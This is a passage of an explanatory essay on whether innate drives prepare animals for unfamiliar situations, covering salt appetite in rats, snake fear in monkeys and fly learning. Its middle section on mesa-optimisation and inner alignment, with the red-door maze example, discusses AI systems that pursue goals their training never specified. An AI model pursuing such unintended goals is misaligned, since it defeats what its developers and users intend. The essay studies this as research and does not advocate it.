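# Evolution as an outer optimiser: can innate drives prepare animals for situations they have not met?

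## What selection, reward and learning each do

Through natural selection, inherited traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more copies of their genes. Learning is a change in one organism's behaviour that results from its own experience. Innate drives, such as hunger, thirst, fear and curiosity, are motivations whose basic wiring an animal inherits. Selection shaped these drives over many generations, and they shape what an animal learns to seek and avoid. Biologists and psychologists have long asked how far inherited drives can prepare an animal for a situation it has never met. Computer scientists ask this too, because they build systems that learn from a reward set in advance.

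### Two loops, one inside the other

*The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: organisms differ in their traits, they differ in fitness, and offspring inherit the traits. Fitness here measures how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, either directly or through relatives, which carry some of the same genes. Siblings share half of their genes by descent on average, and first cousins share an eighth. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) retells a joke the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane based on these fractions, that he would gladly die for two brothers or eight first cousins.

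Suppose the mice in a field differ slightly in how strongly their brains respond to the taste of fat. In lean winters, the mice with the stronger response eat more of the fattiest seeds, survive more often and leave more young, and the young inherit the response. After enough generations, nearly every mouse in the field has the stronger response. No mouse needs to know anything about winters or descendants. This selection is the outer loop, the slower process that determines what a learner starts with.

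The inner loop is learning within one lifetime. A young mouse with the inherited taste finds a fatty seed under a hedge, likes it, and goes back to the hedge the next night. Its genome held no information about this hedge. More generally, Abrantes and colleagues describe evolution as slowly changing the reward function (the rule that turns states or events into the signal an animal learns from), and learning as quickly adjusting the animal's policy (its rule for choosing what to do) to get more pleasure and less pain. Through changes in DNA, the outer loop also alters the body, the learning machinery and the behaviours an animal has from birth.

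The term "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the idea to animals in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Primary rewards work through processes that evolution hard-wired because they mattered to reproduction. Anything that reliably predicts a primary reward becomes a secondary reward through learning, as the hedge does for the mouse. They also place the reward signal inside the animal, so the mouse's reward depends on its hunger as well as on the seed. A genetic change can therefore alter what an animal finds rewarding without any change in its surroundings.

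In artificial systems, an engineer usually writes the reward function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts this with animal motivation, which researchers ultimately trace to evolution across generations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced some kind of preferences inside them.

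The psychologist Clark Hull thought that few of these preferences were innate. In his theory, bodily needs give rise to a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and all other motives derive from these through learning. Experiments collected by Singh and colleagues contradict this. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. A learned reward stops motivating an animal unless it is often paired again with the primary reward it predicts, but the chance to explore kept motivating animals without any such pairing. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that exploring pays off. The better explanation is that curiosity is itself innate, which matters here because a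 curious animal seeks out new things.

The loops run at very different speeds. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes them in computing terms, with each inner learner starting from scratch and taking billions of learning steps before the outer process takes one, after which the learner is gone. The mouse passes on its genes, but what it learned about hedges dies with it unless others picked it up by watching.

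### Why drives, and not a wish to spread genes

Animals did not inherit a single desire to leave as many copies of their genes as possible and then work out everything else for themselves, though in principle they might have. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight gives the example of a friend who, when asked why she bought a grapefruit, will mention hunger or fun, never the number of her genes in future generations.

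In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why evolution would produce drives for things like food, mating and company rather than a drive to spread genes. First, these drives require less reasoning. Food, mating and company are easy to pursue directly, and in the ancestral environment they went along with survival and reproduction. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Second, these drives require less information in the genome. Early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA exists, so the genome would have had to specify a model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness. Models of food and pain can be far shorter because animals sense both directly.

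Drives therefore track proxies, things that went with fitness in the past, as sweetness went with energy. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* quotes the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who made this point by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". The same page points out that if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who get too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which they do not.

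### The puzzle

A variant spreads because of what it did for the organisms that carried it, in the places where they lived. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) point out in *How evolution learns to generalise* that selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that has not yet arrived. Yet some animals cope with settings their ancestors never met, as when foxes feed from dustbins and pigeons nest on window ledges. *How to fit in*, a modelling study of how cells respond to their surroundings, similarly notes that a well-adapted response to an environment the lineage has never experienced departs from the usual "myopic" picture of selection.

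Kouvaris and colleagues propose that past selection can be good preparation for a new environment to the extent that the new environment shares regularities with the old. This requires no more foresight than a learning program needs to read a new handwritten seven after seeing a thousand others. The program can read it because the new seven shares its structure with the old ones.

### Three grades of novelty

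A situation can be new to an individual animal even though its ancestors often met it. A lamb has no experience of cold before its first winter, but its ancestors lived through many winters, and it grows a thick fleece in time.

A situation can also be an unfamiliar example of a kind that an animal's ancestors often met. A traveller at a foreign market might bite into a fruit that she has never tasted, and perhaps none of her ancestors had either, but they did eat other sweet, ripe fruit.

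A situation can also be of a new kind, with no counterpart in the ancestors' history on which selection could have acted. One example, from dynomight, is donating sperm or eggs to a clinic. A man can now have hundreds of children he never meets, but most men feel no urge to do so, because no ancestor had the option.

Whether a situation is a new instance or a new kind depends partly on how one describes it. A refrigerator is unprecedented as an electrical appliance but ordinary as a closed place with food in it. Hubinger and colleagues face the same problem when they count the "instances" that make up an environment, and they concede that it can be divided at several levels. The relevant description here is the one that matches what the animal's drives and senses respond to, so to a hungry person the refrigerator is a place with food in it. Each case below is placed on the scale from new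 instance to new kind, though some of the placements are open to argument.

### Four routes from past selection to future use

An old trait is most simply useful in the future when the same situation recurs, as winter, thirst and predators do. The animal needs no experience of its own if its lineage met the situation often enough and its genome has kept the response. This prepares the animal only for situations that are new to it but not to its lineage.

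An inherited drive can apply to more new situations if it tracks something general. A taste for sweetness is not tied to a list of particular fruits, so it also works on unfamiliar ones. Hubinger and colleagues note that a proxy such as sweetness is useful only where its link to fitness is fairly stable, and they illustrate the problem with a toy example. A program is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" receive the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program may go to either, and its training record does not show which. A general drive can therefore extend to the wrong new instances as well as the right ones. When an inherited drive fails because its proxy is no longer linked to fitness, the failure is called mismatch.

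A drive can also guide learning. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a hungry person who opens a fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution instilled the hunger, not the act of opening the fridge, which the person had to learn. The means can therefore be new, but the end is inherited. If the reward no longer matches what improves fitness, a good learner will only pick up harmful behaviour sooner.

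Why would selection leave so much to learning when it could have built the right behaviour in from the start? Hubinger and colleagues have a small model of this. Let P be the total amount of selecting that the outer process can do, in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Let N be the number of different situations, each of which calls for its own behaviour. An organism that can do x bits of searching for itself costs the outer process f(x) bits to produce, and what is left has to cover all N situations. The total for each situation is then

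(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the outer process does best at the x that makes this largest. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Take P = 1,000, and suppose that an organism capable of 20 bits of search costs 500. With 10 situations, built-in behaviour alone gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, and the searching organism gets 500/10 + 20 = 70, so instinct wins. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 25, and instinct loses. The more varied the world, the better it pays to produce organisms that work things out on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and what they chiefly have in mind is search inside the organism, such as planning, but the arithmetic applies to learning as well. They use it to explain why plants get by on simple fixed responses while animals with nervous systems behave in much more complicated ways.

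The last route prepares the lineage rather than any single animal. If a population keeps producing useful heritable variation, some members may suit a new environment when it comes, and selection can then favour them. Biologists call the capacity to produce such variation evolvability. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA structures under goals that changed from time to time but were always combinations of the same subgoals. The resulting lineages adapted rapidly to combinations they had never faced.

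Kouvaris and colleagues looked for the conditions under which this happens. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another and so turn an embryonic pattern into an adult one, and they scored each adult by its closeness to a target that switched after a set number of generations. The targets came from a class of eight, all built from the same few modules, like insects with or without wings and antennae, and the population met only three of them. When the researchers added noise to the targets or penalised connections between genes, the evolved network also tended to produce members of the class that the population had never met. Without some such pressure, selection can over-fit, which means that it settles on a way of developing that reliably produces the old targets and little else.

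Both studies are computer simulations in which the researchers made the future resemble the past. They show that this route is possible, but not how often it occurs in living lineages. It also doesn't protect the individual animals that meet a new situation, since most of the variants may die before the suitable one takes over.

### Where "outer" and "inner" optimisers come from

The description of all this as one optimiser inside another comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Mesa-Optimization*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai sent to a mailing list on 31 December 2003. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, gives as "the classic example" natural selection, which optimised DNA for replication and produced human brains with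 goals of their own.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" to replace "daemon", which they found misleading and too anthropomorphic, and their 2019 paper became the main reference. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in without searching for anything, but the human who designed it is. When one optimiser, such as the training procedure for a neural network, produces a system that is also an optimiser, they call the first the base optimiser and the second a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word that they translate as "below". In their biological example, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Most organisms, including plants, are not mesa-optimisers, because they only carry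 out responses that selection has already settled.

That paper also uses "inner" and "outer", but to name problems rather than optimisers. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-optimiser's objective to agree with the base optimiser's, and outer alignment is the problem of getting the base optimiser's objective to agree with what the programmers wanted. Evolution had no programmers, so only the inner problem has a counterpart in biology. According to the entry on LessWrong, earlier work on the idea had already used the term "inner optimizer", along with "optimization daemons". dynomight calls evolution the "outer optimizer" and people "inner optimizers", and adds that talk of evolution "trying" is shorthand for some genes leaving more copies than others. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, extends the pattern to companies, where bankruptcy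 plays the role that death plays in biology. Here, "outer optimiser" means the outer loop described as if it pursued an objective.

Evolution became the standard example mainly because there was no other. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that evolution is the only process we know of that created general intelligence, and that this intelligence does not aim at what evolution selected for. People who warn that a trained AI system might end up with goals its training never specified can therefore point to a precedent. Hubinger and colleagues were more careful than many who followed them. They offered evolution as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history, as *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* does from the size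 of the human population. People also dispute whether fitness is an objective at all.

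## Salt appetite in rats that had never lacked salt

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their feed, so most never run short of it, whereas wild animals often do. An experimenter can therefore give a laboratory rat a need that it has never felt but its ancestors often did. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* with rats that had learned to dread the taste of salt.

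### The lever and the brine

The researchers implanted a thin tube in the mouth of each of twelve female rats so that they could deliver liquid whether or not the rat wanted to drink. They used three metal levers as signals. When the first slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat received a dose of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater and made the rats gape in disgust. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, signalled a dose of sugar water. Nothing followed the third lever. The liquids arrived whether or not the rat touched the levers. Psychologists call this arrangement Pavlovian, as opposed to instrumental, where the animal's own action brings about the outcome.

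After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night the researchers injected the rats with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a steroid hormone. Together these drugs mimic the signals the brain gets when the body is short of sodium, and they produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The researchers then brought out the levers again but delivered no liquid, so no rat could find out that salt now tasted good.

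The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant, although their mouths were empty.

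The researchers delivered the brine again only at this point. The rats showed 40 times more signs of pleasure than on any earlier day, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. The lever, however, became no more attractive than it had been before they tasted anything. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a milder salt solution, against 2.67 ml in their normal state. Five days of free access to salt then restored their sodium, and they partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

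The study used only twelve rats, and the test for immediate approach gave a p-value of 0.038, which would not be strong evidence on its own. But the change was large, and essentially every rat showed it. Drugs produced the appetite rather suddenly, so a natural salt shortage might act differently. Robinson and Berridge also suggest that learning to approach one metal lever for sugar may have made it easier for the rats to find another attractive. That might explain why they nibbled a lever at all, but not why they chose the salt lever and ignored the third one.

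Robinson and Berridge cite a forerunner from 1978, in which sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana solution if that flavour had once come with salt. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in the next on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt side and normal rats the water side. When the researchers swapped the two groups' states, the preferences reversed. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal doesn't show what it has learned until the knowledge is useful. The 2013 experiment also showed that the new state could overturn a strong aversion and make the rats want to get hold of the cue itself.

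### Why a stored value cannot explain it

In the simplest models of reinforcement learning, an animal keeps one number for each cue, its value, and changes that number only when the outcome is better or worse than predicted. Leaving aside rewards that come later, the rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the stored value, r is the reward that follows the cue, and α is the learning rate, a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose a dose of brine is worth −1 and α is 0.2. The salt lever starts at 0, falls to −0.2 after one dose and −0.36 after two, and is very close to −1 after fifty. On the test day that is the only number the rat has for the lever, so it should back away.

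If the lever were shown without the brine, r would be 0 and the lever's value would rise to −0.8, then −0.64, and so on towards zero. It would never rise above zero, and a neutral value would not explain why rats jump on the lever and gnaw it.

*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post by Steve Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain with AI safety in mind, considers some other explanations. The rats could not have copied another rat, because they had never seen one near a lever. A fixed reflex to levers could not explain their behaviour either, because the rats had to learn the arbitrary link between lever and salt. A program that could evaluate its true reward function on imagined outcomes would behave as the rats did. Byrnes doubts that a brain could do this, because the true reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations in several brain regions,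 and an animal can hardly reproduce all of that for an imagined meal.

### A learned prediction and an inherited valuation

The remaining explanation combines learning and inheritance. During training, the rat learns that the lever predicts a salty taste. Inherited circuits then make that taste attractive or repellent depending on the state of the body. Neither would be enough alone, because the rat inherits nothing about levers and has never found strong salt pleasant. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how attractive a learned cue is depends on the animal's internal state when it meets the cue.

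Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula, which Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever. The version that suits this case is

Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′

Here Ṽ is the cue's current pull, r is the learned value of the outcome it predicts, V′ is the learned value of what follows that outcome, and γ is a discount for later outcomes. κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and equals 1 when that state is the same as it was during training. Since log 1 is 0, the formula then gives the learned value unchanged.

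If nothing of interest follows the brine, the last term is zero for the salt lever. Zhang and colleagues use −1.3 as the learned value of an intensely salty taste in their simulations. When κ is 2, the pull is −1.3 + ln 2 ≈ −0.61, so the lever still repels the rat, though less than before. When κ is 5, the highest value they show, the pull is −1.3 + ln 5 ≈ 0.31, and the rat should approach. The sign changes when κ reaches about 3.7. The learned value stays at −1.3 throughout, so the aversion can return once the rat has enough sodium.

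The same paper has a version that multiplies r by κ, for cases where a state makes an attractive cue more or less attractive. Here it fails, because 5 × −1.3 is −6.5 and the rat would retreat even further. Multiplying by a negative number would change the sign but reverse the ranking. Three brines worth −0.5, −1 and −1.5 would become worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the most disgusting would rank highest. Adding the same amount to each value keeps the brines in order.

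This formula describes the reversal more than it explains it. For it to work, κ must be large for salt cues and near 1 for sugar cues, and Zhang and colleagues simply assume that each appetite has its own κ. But the rats had no chance to learn which taste went with the new state, so they must have inherited the link between salt appetite and the taste of salt.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) derive the change of sign from the animal's need for sodium. In their model, drive increases as the body's sodium level moves further from its ideal, and a taste is rewarding to the extent that the animal expects it to reduce the drive. Suppose that drive is the square of the distance from the ideal, that the ideal level is 10, and that the rat expects a salty taste to raise its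 level by 2. A rat whose level is 6 expects its drive to fall from 16 to 4, so the taste has a reward of 12. A rat already at 10 expects its drive to rise from 0 to 4, so the same taste has a reward of −4.

The predicted gain starts above zero, before any experience, and the animal corrects it as it learns what the drink does to its body. Duriez and colleagues justify this innate starting value by noting that the first infusion of salt already triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. However, they model rats choosing what to drink, so the rat would still need to have learned to link the lever with the taste.

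### Rats that had to taste first

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) compares the lever result with work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

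In a separate experiment, some rats first had sessions in which they occasionally received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without having to do anything to get them. When tested thirsty, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Apparently they had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

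Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier experiments, rats with a new salt appetite did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

Byrnes suggests that the important difference is how soon the outcome follows. In his account, the brain learns from past experience to make a general forecast of how well things are going. It also makes many narrower forecasts of particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these narrow forecasts according to the body's current state. The general forecast could not have helped in either experiment, because the rats had no experience of the outcome in the new state. The narrow forecasts could help, but Byrnes proposes that they fade quickly when there is a delay or a few steps before the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the brine arrived as it withdrew.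 A thirsty rat had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap before it could swallow.

One of Balleine's early experiments supports this, with both results appearing in the same animals. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full, but did not go on to open the flap in front of the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Hunger affected flap opening at once, while lever pressing still followed its old value. The smell of food behind the flap might have been responsible, but a later, more systematic study of timing also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

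Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague looks at first like a counterexample. Rats lived with two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For one group, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were swapped. The researchers then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and gave all the rats a salt appetite for the test. The appetite made the rats press more, even though they had had to walk to the drink during training. But the two groups pressed equally often, so they can't have been pressing because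 the lever had brought them salt. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the cage had come to predict salt directly, and that the excited rats did the most obvious thing there, which was to press the lever. This fits well, although he proposed it after the result was known.

Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt his own reading. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats did not need to taste it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. Rats can therefore pick up the relevant experience outside the experiment. The rats in the salt experiment may have done so by eating slightly salty feed when they were slightly short of sodium. Byrnes thinks this less likely, and it would require the rats to generalise from faintly salty feed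 to a brine that had disgusted them at least fifty times. Even so, rats raised with closely monitored sodium levels would make a better test.

The 2024 essay replaces the 2020 post, which Byrnes marked as deprecated because it contained "lots of mistakes and confusions". For instance, the earlier post treated nibbling the lever as a plan for getting salt, although the lever never did anything. In January 2026 he added that the newer account was oversimplified too. After gagging on watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about it, so in people at least, some forecasts of bodily events seem to extend further into the future than Byrnes had allowed.

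### The circuits behind the appetite

Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after activity, to see which parts of the brain were active in another 21 rats divided among four conditions. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos was 1,700% higher in rats that had both the appetite and the salt lever than in normal rats. The appetite alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. With only about five rats per condition, the exact percentages deserve little weight, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

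Recordings from single neurons are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues report an experiment that used tones instead of levers. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired strongly to the sugar tone but not to the salt tone. Once the rats had a salt appetite, but before they had tasted salt again, the same region responded at least as strongly to the salt tone.

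The natural appetite depends on two hormones, angiotensin II and aldosterone. According to *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control of Sodium Appetite* (2021), together they increase salt appetite more than either does alone. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues found that sodium deficiency changes how midbrain dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt.

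In a recent preprint, *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation of sodium appetite*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse change, as the need for salt goes away. They infused salt solutions into rats' mouths while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In rats that received enough salt to satisfy the appetite, the dopamine response dropped sharply, followed shortly by the eager behaviour. This happened only after the rats had received about as much sodium as they usually lose in such a depletion.

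Rats' responses to food cues are similarly flexible. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that once rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any further pairing of cue and food. *Reward Bases* (2024) models how a brain might do this by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and weighting each value by current need, so that a change in need changes the total at once.

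Experience can still alter an inherited appetite. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, gave rats nothing but a 2% salt solution to drink for one day. Five weeks later the rats still preferred water to a mild saline that rats normally like, and in an earlier test an injection of angiotensin II had not overcome the aversion. Greenwood and colleagues did not deplete their rats of sodium, and angiotensin alone does not reproduce the combined signals of a sodium shortage. This may be why their result seems at odds with the behaviour of the rats that rushed to a lever after fifty doses of something much saltier.

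### What selection put in place

The 2020 post described the genome as "trying" to install the goal of eating salt when short of it, and said it had succeeded. A commenter objected that selection had favoured only fitness, yet the rats ended up with no concept of fitness. In the commenter's view, they had complicated machinery that looks like a simple wish for salt only because people have similar machinery and find the result natural.

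Rats inherit an appetite for a taste that has usually come from sodium, so a sodium shortage can also lead them to drink lithium. Duriez and colleagues note that the nerve fibres that carry the taste of sodium also respond to lithium, and that sodium-depleted rats with no experience of either salt cannot tell them apart. These rats drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, although lithium chloride does nothing for the shortage and researchers use it to make rats sick.

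The objection doesn't undermine the experiment. The commenter accepted that the rats valued something they had never experienced as good, and attributed this to a regularity that earlier rats had also experienced. Byrnes replied that "trying" was a metaphor, and that he was comparing the genome to a programmer who writes the part of a system that steers a separate learning part. On that comparison, it is fair to say that inherited circuits got the learning part to seek salt the first time the rats needed it. It would be wrong to conclude that selection had aimed at salt, or that the circuits would respond sensibly to a shortage that no ancestor had faced.

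There is good reason to think that the rats' ancestors did face salt shortages. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (2023) draws on the physiologist Derek Denton, who pointed out that large areas of the planet contain very little sodium. Most plants contain little, and rain, rivers and lakes usually have almost none. Hormones can reduce the body's losses but not stop them, so many land animals, including human ancestors, have lived with a chronic mild shortage and had to look for salt. Robinson and Berridge mention a report of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

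The rats' ancestors had therefore faced sodium shortages, although these rats had not, which makes this one of the easier kinds of novelty for an innate drive to handle. Only the metal lever had no counterpart in their ancestors' world, and the rats had learned what it signalled before they ever needed salt.

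## Fears that are learned quickly, and dangers that are missed

The salt-starved rats inherited an appetite but had to learn what the lever predicted. Inheritance can also affect learning itself, making some associations much easier to learn than others. Psychologists call this prepared learning. The best-known example is the Garcia effect, named after John Garcia, who studied it in the 1960s. Rats easily learn to avoid a taste that came before a bout of illness, but they rarely connect the illness with a light or a sound. When an electric shock replaces the illness, the pattern reverses, so the rats can evidently perceive and learn from both kinds of cue. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* attributes the effect to conditions in nature, where a taste is much more likely to indicate bad food than a light or a sound is.

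A rat with this bias can learn to avoid a poison that none of its ancestors ever ate, as long as the poison has a taste. The bias can also produce mistakes. Wine made Dickinson sick on holiday in Sicily, but he developed an aversion to watermelon.

### Monkeys watching frightened monkeys

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while most raised in a laboratory are not. But in early experiments by Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and others, most of the laboratory monkeys became intensely afraid of snakes after a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything in this way, or only certain things.

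To find out, they needed a monkey as frightened of flowers as of snakes. None was available, so they edited videotape instead. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers. Both versions therefore showed exactly the same fearful reactions.

Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched the tapes in twelve sessions over three to four weeks. One group saw the filmed monkeys panic at toy snakes, and the other group saw them panic at flowers. Both groups also saw them reach calmly over wooden blocks for a treat. Before and after the sessions, the researchers put food behind a physical toy snake or bunch of silk flowers, depending on the group, and timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object for the food. They also counted twelve signs of fear, such as grimacing, clutching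 the cage and raised fur.

Before the tapes, both groups reached for the food quickly. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated much longer over the toy snakes than over the blocks and showed more signs of fear. The flower group reached over the flowers as readily as before. The published statistics correspond to p-values just under 0.02 on both measures, which is respectable for 22 animals but not overwhelming. Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys in a second apparatus but left out the details, partly because some results fell just short of significance. However, a companion experiment with more complicated tapes had already shown the same pattern.

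Flowers don't seem to be harder than snakes for monkeys to learn about. These flowers were brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes, and in another of the researchers' experiments monkeys learned at about the same speed whether a filmed flower or a filmed snake signalled food. Movement cannot explain the difference either, because the snakes in the edited tapes and the tests were rubber toys. The frightening tapes also don't seem to have made the monkeys jumpy about snakes in general. In the companion experiment every monkey saw both objects, and of the thirteen that saw another monkey panic at flowers but stay calm around snakes, only two came to fear the snakes.

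A harder objection is that all the panic in the footage was originally a reaction to a snake. If monkeys react to snakes in a special way, the footage would have looked more convincing with a snake in it. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Cook and Mineka showed twenty other monkeys similar tapes with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and the monkeys learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit.

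None of these monkeys had encountered snakes or crocodiles before, so the danger was new to them as individuals. Their readiness to learn the fear extended even to a rubber crocodile, an odd instance of that danger. Cook and Mineka mention the psychologist Arne Öhman's suggestion that mammals are ready to fear reptiles because early mammals had to survive among them. The experiments can't test that explanation, because researchers can't vary the monkeys' evolutionary history.

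### Forty generations of flies

Fruit flies breed fast enough for experimenters to control the conditions in which a population evolves. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, kept populations of flies in environments where quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, could be paired with a colour or an odour, and varied how reliable each pairing was. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the doctoral dissertation in which this work began, describes the design as fully factorial, so the populations covered every combination of reliable and unreliable odours with reliable and unreliable colours.

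After 40 generations the researchers tested how well the flies learned. In populations where odour had been reliable and colour had not, the flies had become more sensitive to quinine's pairing with odour and less sensitive to its pairing with colour. Where colour had been the reliable cue, the flies learned better about colour. A general change in learning ability would not explain shifts in both directions.

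The researchers built environments and waited to see whether these would produce the selection that their model predicted, as Stephens explains in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a University of Minnesota press release. They did not choose the flies that learned best about odours and breed from them, so the experiment is closer to what happens in nature than ordinary selective breeding would be. According to the release, reliability over many generations determines what animals can and cannot learn. That claim is stronger than the finding, which was about how readily the flies learned each association.

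A fly in one of these populations inherits a bias towards one type of cue, but it has to learn the particular colour or odour from its own experience. Prepared learning can therefore help with a new colour or odour. The bias helps only as far as that type of cue predicts quinine. If quinine began to go with colours instead, a fly from an odour population would learn this more slowly than its ancestors did 40 generations earlier.

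### When a fixed response beats learning

Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise Stephens's 1991 explanation of why animals have some fixed responses instead of learning them all from experience. Learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. When events stay the same from one generation to the next, an animal can inherit the right response and avoid the errors it would make while learning it. When events change from day to day, what an animal learns one day doesn't help it the next.

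In an earlier experiment with this pattern, fly populations evolved better learning. The researchers offered flies two fruit-flavoured foods to lay eggs on and added bitter quinine to one, the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and the orange in even-numbered ones. An inherited dislike of pineapple would have been wrong in half the generations, but a fly that learned which food was bitter could rely on the lesson for the rest of that generation.

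A simple comparison shows where the balance lies. Suppose that an animal often meets a certain berry, which is safe in most generations and poisonous in the others. Let p be the share of generations in which the berry is safe, and let q be the share of encounters in which a learner does the right thing. An animal that always eats the berry is right in a share p of encounters on average, so the learner does better when

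q > p

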